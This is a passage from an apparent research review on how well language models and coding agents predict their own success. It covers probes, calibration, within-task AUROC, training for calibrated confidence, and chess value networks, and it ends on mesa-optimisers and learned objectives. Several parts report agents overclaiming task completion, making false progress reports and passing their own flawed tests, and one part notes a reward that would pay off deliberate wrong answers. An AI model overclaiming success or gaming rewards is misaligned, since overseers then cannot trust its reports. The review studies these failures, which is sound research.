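Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changed the chance of success. They estimated these changes using rollouts from the end of each paragraph. They call the coordinates this probe relies on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward. In the solutions they plotted, one such coordinate peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

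The overall relation was much weaker than these examples suggest. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the estimated value by more than 0.3, which makes the task easier because most of those paragraphs are clear improvements or clear mistakes. Even so, the average rank correlation across layers was 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. With a threshold of 0.1, it was 0.15. The probe's inputs also contained some information about later paragraphs, because the researchers scaled each coordinate using its average and spread over the whole response.

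The probe was nevertheless useful for search. After each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and the search kept the one with the highest predicted change. The table shows accuracy on MATH problems, averaged over three models and three runs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most likely token at every point | 61.3 |
| Implicit PRM | 63.5 |
| Majority vote | 65.0 |
| Random choice among four candidates | 66.1 |
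| The model's own probability that a candidate is correct | 67.3 |
| Probe for changes in value | 72.3 |

Random choice is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same sampling but doesn't judge the solutions. The probe beat it by 2.3, 7.9 and 8.3 points on the three models. A probe trained on MATH also helped the Llama model on grade-school problems, scoring 94.4 percent against 90.7 for random choice. The size of these gains is uncertain, because Xu and colleagues used the layer that worked best and some of the baselines behaved oddly. For one model, majority voting scored 64.8 percent, lower than the 69.6 percent from a single solution generated by picking the most likely token at each step.

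In this search, an outside program reads the activations and picks the paragraph, much as it would with any process reward model. The gain shows that the activations contain information about which paragraphs help, but not whether the model uses that information when it writes without the probe.

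## How well do models judge their own unfinished work?

A developer can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed and compare the stated probability with the result. This works with any model that answers prompts, whereas reading a forecast from activations, as *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) does for coding agents, requires access to the model's internals.

### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures of self-evaluation, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of them, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a question with its own earlier answer and must choose between "True" and "False". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50 percent and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration a good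 deal. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, but less for programs and written-out mathematics than for short answers.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has written anything. In reinforcement-learning terms, this is the value of the bare question. Kadavath and colleagues trained a value head to predict it, using labels derived from 30 sampled answers per question, which were in effect rollout success rates. The training questions contained no partial work, but the forecasts for mathematical word problems still rose when the prompt included a hint towards the solution, and they responded sensibly to misleading hints. The opening steps of a solution work much like a hint, so this was early evidence that a model could learn to evaluate partial solutions.

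### Calibration and discrimination

The table shows scores for three invented sets of forecasts for a model that succeeds on 4 of 10 tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates across groups of similar forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination. Ordinary critics are trained to reduce this same error.

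| Forecasts | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for every task | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 for each success, 0.85 for each failure | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 for five tasks, three of which succeed; 0.2 for the other five, one of which succeeds | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

If 40% of attempts succeed, a forecast of 0.4 for every attempt is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which ones to check. Forecasts of 0.95 for every success and 0.85 for every failure rank the attempts perfectly, but anyone who took them literally would expect 85% of the failures to succeed.

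Calibration is easier to repair than the ability to distinguish successes from failures. With some past results, a developer can fit a rule that lowers every forecast but keeps their order. The rule leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it cannot help if the forecasts for successes and failures are similar.

In the P(IK) experiments, a value head trained only on trivia questions ranked arithmetic problems well, but its probabilities were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, higher than its 0.86 on trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was a poor 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised the arithmetic AUROC to 0.99 and cut the Brier score to 0.042. When predicting the missing last word of a passage, the trivia-trained head ranked poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61, and its probabilities were uniformly too low.

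### Forecasts by coding agents

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast above its actual success rate. Most had an AUROC better than chance, meaning they tended to give higher forecasts for tasks they went on to solve than for tasks they failed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling these tasks apart, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

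In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tracked models' forecasts of their own success during longer tasks. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems reported in real software projects. The models worked as agents, calling tools to read files, edit code and run tests. After each tool call, the researchers asked the model for the probability that it would eventually succeed, and they asked once more after it submitted its solution.

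All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models' forecasts first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their AUROC. Their forecasts then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC dropped below its starting level. For several Sonnet models, it recovered when they reflected on the submitted answer. The four models run with reasoning on did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and sometimes did worse.

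A stated forecast may differ from whatever guides a model's behaviour, although the two largely agreed in a separate experiment on costly decisions.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder tasks and had a second copy of the same model forecast the chance of success. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. The second copy could read the code but not run it. After seeing the finished solution, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average forecast of 73 percent, compared with a true success rate of 35 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was 77 percent and its success rate 22 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5's were 61 and 27 percent.

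Each cell below gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

| Model | Before work began | Finished solution | Finished solution, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.64 | 0.37 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.64 |

All three models separated their successes from their failures slightly better before the work than after it, but the sample is too small to show that the difference is real. Only 22 to 35 solutions per model were correct, and the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The models' overconfidence, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

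Asking the three models to look for bugs lowered all their forecasts. GPT's forecasts fell almost as much on correct solutions (0.11) as on incorrect ones (0.12), so the instruction made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. Rescaling GPT's original forecasts reduced the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than the bug search did. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more on incorrect solutions than on correct ones, as they should if the check is useful, but neither difference was statistically significant.

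Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude's average fell from 58 to 37 to 17 percent, and the other two models' averages also fell. The forecasts for attempts that eventually succeeded and those that failed stayed within 5 points of each other at every stage. Claude's average forecast fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38.

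Calibrated forecasts would have averaged 27 percent for Claude at all three points, since each average covers the same attempts. A steady rise or fall in the average therefore means the forecasts were miscalibrated at some stage, so the Sonnet models' rising forecasts were miscalibrated too. The forecasts may have moved in opposite directions because the set-ups differed. The Sonnet models forecast their own work in progress, while the second copy in the later study received a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion.

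### Newer models and other tasks

Models were also overconfident about command-line tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure systems or process data. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to forecast their chance of success from the task description alone, then measured each model's success rate over 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The other two models, each with 9 billion parameters, were more overconfident, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Every model lowered its forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by less than its success rate fell. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88 percent chance of success on one task that it failed all 32 times.

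*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. Each task had a list of requirements. After every action, the model reported which requirements it had met so far and which it expected to meet by the end, with a confidence for each report. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop an object.

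All eight models began by forecasting nearly complete success. Their forecasts became more accurate as they worked and gathered more evidence, but were still too high after the task had ended. Their judgements of current progress got worse over the same period, and late in a task they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points.

The models' confidence in their outcome forecasts had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 before the tasks and 0.72 to 0.81 during them. The AUROC rose for only three of the eight models. This comparison is rough because the forecasts themselves changed, but it gives no sign that confidence generally became better at separating correct forecasts from wrong ones.

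Some studies look at what agents do with finished work instead of asking for probabilities. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests on the same program. An agent submitted its code when it judged a request complete. Hidden tests rejected 16 to 34 percent of these submissions, depending on the model, some because an earlier undetected mistake was still in the code. Models that reviewed finished code without being told who wrote it were right 53 percent of the time.

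According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's safety reports for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete, and OpenAI's report for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behaviour.

### Why more evidence may not help

An ideal forecaster would never get worse at ranking attempts by seeing more of each one. Models often fail to benefit from extra information when predicting success, and this can also happen when they predict time. In *AgentTime* (2026), giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 more information about a task did not consistently improve their forecasts of how long they would take.

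Part of the reason may be that the outcome is still open. Suppose half of all unfinished attempts have a 60 percent chance of success and the other half a 40 percent chance. A forecaster that knew these chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.60. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at each step of web research tasks. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 at 90 percent of the way, and 0.85 at the end.

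Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of plan, since confidence in an abandoned approach gives little information about the final answer. On one set of questions, 87 percent of attempts contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach". The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last detected change of plan and reached 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern held among questions of similar difficulty. But steps after the last change also come later in the attempt, where confidence would become more informative anyway. Rollouts from the middle of the attempts would show how much of the outcome was predictable at that point.

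Finished work is already right or wrong, so an open outcome cannot explain why models judge it poorly. They may instead be misled by output that looks plausible. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, about a web browser's dark mode, the forecast chance of success before the work was 45 percent, mainly because the exact name of a setting was uncertain. The forecast made after seeing a sensible-looking solution was 82 percent, but the solution failed. The bug-search experiment tested this explanation, and its results are weak evidence for it in Gemini and Claude and against it in GPT.

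Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found similar behaviour in models that judged other agents' transcripts. In tests of customer-service agents, the judges responded more to confident closing language than to whether the agent had made the required changes. No judge configuration exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at spotting false claims of success, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

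Models might also favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's solutions. Both models rated GPT's solutions higher, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Both were overconfident about each other's solutions as well as their own, so favouring their own work cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence.

An agent that misunderstands a request may build the same misunderstanding into both its program and the tests it writes to check that program. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submitted code once their own tests passed, although passing those tests barely reduced the chance of an error. Outside feedback was more useful. Agents that were told only that a submission had failed repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one attempt.

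The household tasks add direct evidence that errors about single steps carry over into forecasts. Models often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed, for instance after picking up the wrong object. If the outcome forecast stayed the same after these false reports, confidence in it rose on average, though by less than after true ones. If the forecast changed, predicted final completion rose by 31 points and accuracy fell by 27. A longer record can therefore make a model's forecasts less accurate if it includes the model's own mistaken reports.

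### Training for calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to report uncertainty, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence $q$ along with its answer. If $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model receives

$$R-(q-R)^2$$

As with a critic trained on squared error, the model does best when its stated confidence equals the answer's true probability $p$ of being correct. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

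The choice of penalty matters because, with a logarithmic one, a model could earn more by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward at the best confidence is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is −0.19 for an answer with even odds and 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The last column shows the average result across six other sets of questions.

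| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier to give confidence | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. On mathematics, the same method cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier.

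These forecasts come after the answer, but in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger model. Such training can change the ability the model has to predict. When the researchers fine-tuned models on bare labels of what they could solve, the models kept on average only 34 percent of their original performance on mathematics. Reinforcement learning on the same labels preserved all of that performance. It also raised Qwen3-4B's F1 score on its decisions from 0.51 to 0.80, measured against what the model could solve after training.

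In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied the squared penalty to every step of an unfinished task. A 7-billion-parameter agent carried out household tasks described in text and, with each action, stated its chance of eventually succeeding. Four versions of the training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed at about 20 percent.

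Much of that improvement came from learning how rare success was. Failed attempts ran longer, so only 5.7 percent of all steps came from successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. Always forecasting 5.7 percent would have given zero calibration error. Discrimination improved less. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mostly because the agent recognised earlier which tasks it would fail.

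## Do success predictors judge the steps or the difficulty of the task?

A predictor can separate successes from failures by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, without judging any step. Most of the AUROCs in the last two sections compare attempts at different tasks, so they may largely measure how well a predictor recognises difficulty.

### How difficulty alone produces a high AUROC

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could give every attempt at the easy task a 0.9 chance of success and every attempt at the hard task a 0.1 chance. Its AUROC over the 20 attempts would be 0.90, although it would use no information from the attempts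 themselves.

The 10 successes and 10 failures make 100 pairs, and AUROC is the share ranked correctly, with ties counting as half:

| Success on | Failure on | Pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | 0 |

For the 18 pairs from the same task, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. In general, if $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task, the pooled score is

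$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. With 250 tasks of each type, $w$ is 0.0007 and the pooled AUROC is still 0.90. With a single attempt per task, $w$ is zero.

A small $w$ does not prove that a high pooled score comes from judging difficulty, because a predictor that judged steps perfectly would also rank attempts at different tasks correctly. Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish the two explanations, which the pooled score cannot do.

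### How much discrimination survives within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected about 164,000 agent runs, mostly on programming tasks, and compared successes with failures by the same model on the same task. The table gives AUROCs for a predictor that used the opening turns of about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models.

| Information used | Pooled | Within task and model |
|---|---|---|
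| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the success rate for that task and model | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task score stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through 20 turns. EarlyEval, a published monitor, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these runs before the agent acted, but its within-task score was still below 0.58 at the end of a run.

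Probes on activations did no better. For two open models with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, within-task AUROC averaged 0.51 over the first ten turns, where chance is 0.5. For one of these models, the data were precise enough to rule out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not to rule out a weak signal. Three simple measures of length beat that model's best probe in the pooled comparison, but they were also at chance within a task. Question length had also nearly matched a value probe on mathematics problems.

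The within-task signal was stronger later in a run and tended to be stronger for weaker agents. It was 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because each model had only about 60 same-task pairs on average.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in written mathematical reasoning. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter model, applied after four tokens of the solution, had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. When Bulut compared solutions to the same problem, using 256 solutions to each of 22 problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.496. The pooled score fell to 0.59 by the sixteenth token. Bulut's explanation is that the early activations still carry information about the question, which fades as the model writes.

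A probe trained after subtracting each problem's average activations did slightly better within problems, reaching 0.556 at the 32nd token. Probes fitted to single problems detected a strong signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little reasoning. So early activations can contain information about a particular attempt, but these probes detected little of it on most problems.

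### Do the 2026 results conflict?

Four studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how early failure can be predicted, in large part because they compared different things at different times.

| Study | Information used | AUROC | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues (July) | Activations in the first round | Up to 0.86 | No |
| Li and colleagues (August) | Stated confidence and token probabilities, halfway through | At most 0.60 on average | No |
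| Gill and colleagues (October) | Actions and results from complete runs | 0.77 to 0.95 | Yes |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues (October) | Early turns or activations | About 0.50 to 0.55 | Yes |

#### Probes in the first round

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained linear probes to predict whether three small models would fail at tasks in a crafting game and a simulated shop. In the crafting game, the first-round AUROC was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. They tested each probe only on tasks it had not been trained on, so it could not rely on memorised outcomes, but it could still recognise features of hard tasks. They had four or eight attempts at every task but don't report how well the probes distinguished failed from successful attempts at the same task.

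Difficulty could therefore explain the first-round results, but it is a less obvious explanation for one model's results in the shop, where AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third on the same tasks. The probe may have picked up information about the attempt, or the model may have needed a few rounds to represent the task's difficulty. The agents were also weak, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found more within-task signal in weak agents.

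#### Uncertainty during web research

Li and colleagues also pooled different questions, so knowledge of difficulty could have raised their scores. But the scores were low halfway through, which suggests that the models' confidence reflected little about either the question or the attempt. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it asked whether the next step would find relevant information, not whether the final answer would be right. However, two prompts that did ask about the final answer produced a similar pattern in one model.

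They grouped one model's questions by how many of eight attempts succeeded, which partly controlled for difficulty. Just before the last detected change of plan, AUROC was 0.49 on hard questions, 0.54 on medium ones and 0.57 on easy ones. Five steps after the change, it was 0.74, 0.82 and 0.77, respectively. The groups were broad, so difficulty still varied within each.

Early evidence may also be scarce. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models review failed conversations and agent runs and rate how much each turn mattered to the failure. The models rated only 5 to 11 percent of turns as highly relevant, and the first such turn came on average 59 to 84 percent of the way through, depending on the dataset. Models given the outcome may miss early causes, but the late position of these turns fits the rise in AUROC towards the end of a run.

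#### Separating complete runs of the same task

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, held both the task and the model fixed. They fitted a separate classifier to about 33 labelled runs of each task and tested it on that task's remaining runs. The best classifiers had average AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain these scores, but the classifiers used complete runs, so the scores are weak evidence of how well success can be predicted partway through a run.

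Timing does not explain the whole gap with Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results. Even on complete runs, their predictors reached only 0.59 to 0.66 within tasks in two of their collections. Those predictors were applied to unfamiliar tasks, while Gill and colleagues' classifiers could learn what success and failure looked like on a single task. The two studies also used different benchmarks and represented the runs differently.

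Gill and colleagues' Precog-RM needs less data for each new task. It is a small network that turns a run into a vector $z$, trained so that successes and failures on the same task end up far apart. For a new task, it averages the vectors of a few labelled successes to get $c_+$ and of a few failures to get $c_-$. The predicted chance of success depends on the distance $d$ to each average:

$$\hat p=\frac{e^{-d(z,c_+)}}{e^{-d(z,c_+)}+e^{-d(z,c_-)}}$$

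A version trained on unfinished runs can stop a run once its prediction is confident enough. At a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45 percent of customer-service runs early and predicted the outcome correctly for 84 percent of those. On a benchmark of tasks that require calling software functions, it stopped 37 percent early and was correct for 90 percent of those. It was near chance on medical diagnosis, where it seldom made a confident prediction. The 84 and 90 percent figures are accuracies rather than within-task AUROCs, and always predicting success would also be accurate on a task that the agent nearly always solves.

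The researchers then used Precog-RM while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on customer-service tasks. Precog-RM stopped runs early and supplied the predicted outcome as the reward. One setting cut training computation by 47.3 percent, and the trained model solved 31.9 percent of test tasks, compared with 35.0 percent after ordinary GRPO and 20.8 percent before training. The gap between the two trained models is within the variation between runs. A more cautious setting cut training computation by 10.1 percent, and the resulting model solved 35.6 percent of test tasks.

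Even this saving does not show that Precog-RM distinguished good runs from bad ones on the same task. GRPO compares rewards only within a task. If a predictor recognised very easy and very hard tasks and gave every run of such a task the same reward, GRPO would learn nothing from those tasks but would also use little compute on them. It could still learn from the remaining tasks, whose runs would finish and receive true rewards. A useful control would skip tasks based only on their past success rates.

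### What a test of step value must hold fixed

Comparing attempts at the same task controls for task difficulty but does not isolate the predictor's judgment of a single step. Suppose one attempt contains an error at step 2 and another does not. A predictor could rank them correctly at step 10 because of the earlier error, even if it cannot judge step 10 itself.

A test of step value has to sample several next steps from the same prefix of one task and compare how often the same policy succeeds after each one. A predictor that measures only task difficulty gives all these steps the same score, because they belong to the same task. The policy must stay the same because a step's value depends on which policy continues from it.

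Such tests take a lot of compute, because each step needs about 200 rollouts for a difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 to equal two standard errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran one by having PPO's critic choose among five next steps, and Shan and colleagues ran one with up to eight continuations. Task difficulty also cannot explain why PPO critics tracked value changes at near-chance levels, since that test compared positions within one solution.

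The measured success rate also depends on how many tokens the model is allowed after each step. Bulut found apparent breakthroughs in a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions, where the success rate of continuations limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens suddenly rose. The rise came when the remaining work became short enough to fit within that limit. With 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its solution.

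Bulut therefore compared continuing a solution with starting afresh, using the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine exactly matched comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points, so the earlier work helped. But in 11 of 13 cases, a fresh start with one of the tested budgets also reached a 75 percent success rate. In most cases, then, the earlier text saved computation but wasn't necessary for reaching a solution.

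### Which uses work without judging steps

Early stopping can save computation even if the predictor judges only the difficulty of the task. In the two-task example, abandoning every attempt at the hard task after its first round would keep nine of the ten successes and avoid most of the computation for half the attempts. Ruan and colleagues measured their probes in a similar way. With a target of keeping 90 percent of successful attempts, stopping early saved up to 60.2 percent of generated tokens. A system can meet that target while abandoning almost all attempts at hard tasks, so developers who care about those tasks need to check how many successes are lost on each one.

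Difficulty estimates can help decide which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a budget of 2 million tokens. Choosing tasks using another model's success rates yielded 162 solved tasks on average, compared with 53 when taking tasks in turn. The selection method also used each task's average token use, so difficulty accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate test, adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns did not improve on task selection. They estimate that such a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, to help in that test.

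Another option is to check the agent's confidence only after it finishes. Li and colleagues restarted research tasks when the agent's final confidence was low, and told it that its previous answer was probably wrong. This gave higher accuracy than having the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped midway, for a similar number of steps. Beam search can't wait until the end, because it must choose between next steps on the same task before any of them has led to a final answer.

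## When does predicting success amount to having an objective?

A success predictor estimates whether an outcome will occur, regardless of how anyone uses the estimate. An objective is the criterion a system uses to make choices, so changing the objective changes the choices. In chess, for example, researchers have turned a network that only predicts into a strong player by adding one rule.

### A chess network trained only to predict

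Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. They trained networks with up to 270 million parameters on 15.3 billion of these estimates. Each network receives a position and one possible move and, like the categorical critic, predicts a distribution, here over 128 ranges of winning chance. The average of this distribution is its estimate of the winning chance. Training penalised only inaccurate predictions, and the network played no games.

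Ruoss and colleagues turned the network into a chess player by adding a rule outside it that scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The largest version reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

Other rules could use the same predictions. Suppose the network estimates a 0.90 chance of winning for one move, 0.55 for another, and 0.04 for a move that gives away the queen.

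| Rule | Move played | Behaviour over a game |
|---|---|---|
| Play the highest prediction | 0.90 | Plays to win |
| Play the lowest prediction | 0.04 | Plays to lose |
| Play the prediction nearest 0.5 | 0.55 | Keeps the game level, as a teacher might |
| Record the predictions | None | Plays for nothing |

The network is the same in all four rows, so its predictions alone don't determine what the player pursues. Ruoss and colleagues use a similar reversal with another of their networks, which predicts the winning chance of whoever moves next. After a player's move, that is the opponent, so a player using this network to win chooses the move with the lowest prediction.

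The predictions do limit how well each rule works. Stockfish estimates how a game will go if both sides try to win. A player that chose the move with the lowest estimate would lose quickly to an ordinary opponent, who would take the pieces it gave away. But it would be bad at losing to an opponent that was also trying to lose, because the estimates contain no information about how to force that opponent to win.

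By the definition above, the network and the first rule together have an objective, and the network alone has none. The objective is a high predicted chance of winning, which differs slightly from winning. Moves that lead to certain victory all get the same top prediction, so the player may switch between winning plans without completing any. In one game it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. This behavior can lead to a draw or even a loss, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network gave each of them a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent.

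### When the selection rule is learned

In the example, a programmer wrote the selection rule in code that anyone can read. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network without such a rule. It learned to predict which move Stockfish would choose, and it plays the move it assigns the highest probability. It has no value output and no step that compares moves by their chance of winning. A small version with 9 million parameters solved 65.7 percent of a set of chess puzzles, while a version of the move-scoring network of the same size solved 83.3 percent. Much of that gap arose because far more training examples were available for scoring moves.

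AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero have both kinds of network. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well each network plays on its own, and the table gives ratings from their tournament.

| System | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Both, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The policy networks play well without using a separate value estimate. Training may have led them to compute something like a value estimate internally, or it may have given them a large collection of effective heuristics.

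Like these policy networks, a language model holds any estimate of success and any rule that uses it in the same weights, and no line of code specifies whether the model favours high estimates, favours low ones or ignores them. If a probe finds an estimate in the activations, that estimate may be equivalent to the recorded predictions in the last row of the first table.

A predictor can also perform a search internally. Ruoss and colleagues note that a deep network might carry out several steps of look-ahead across its layers, and their networks did improve with depth up to about 16 layers. This is weak evidence of look-ahead, since depth helps with many kinds of computation. But if a network did work this way, the chance of winning would be its criterion for selecting imagined moves, even if the system only logged the output and never used it to choose an action.

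### Objectives in search and objectives in behaviour

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses in the search the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from the system's actions.

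"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between optimising and having been optimised. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimising. An observer can still assign the cap an objective, such as behaving exactly as a bottle cap behaves. That objective fits the cap's behaviour perfectly but explains none of it, and reading every language model as a soft Q-function has the same problem.

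The chess player that picks the highest prediction minimally meets this definition of an optimiser, because it compares every legal move by an explicit score. Its criterion is not a mesa-objective, since programmers wrote the comparison. The network that imitates Stockfish's moves has a mesa-objective only if training built a search into its weights, though its play might look much the same to an observer, who would infer that it plays to win.

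Hubinger and colleagues expect the difference to matter most in unfamiliar situations. A mesa-optimiser computes its actions from its internal criterion, so its behaviour should keep serving that criterion when conditions change, while learned habits may stop working. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

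Other researchers define goals by behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a question of how well that description models it. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation that compares how probable a system's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were a device following a fixed rule. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott (2024) measures goal-directedness relative to a particular utility function, by modelling how a system with that utility function would be expected to behave. On such a measure, the chess player that picks the move with the lowest predicted chance of winning should count as strongly directed towards losing,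 although its network learned only to estimate that chance.

### The critic as the place where goals lie

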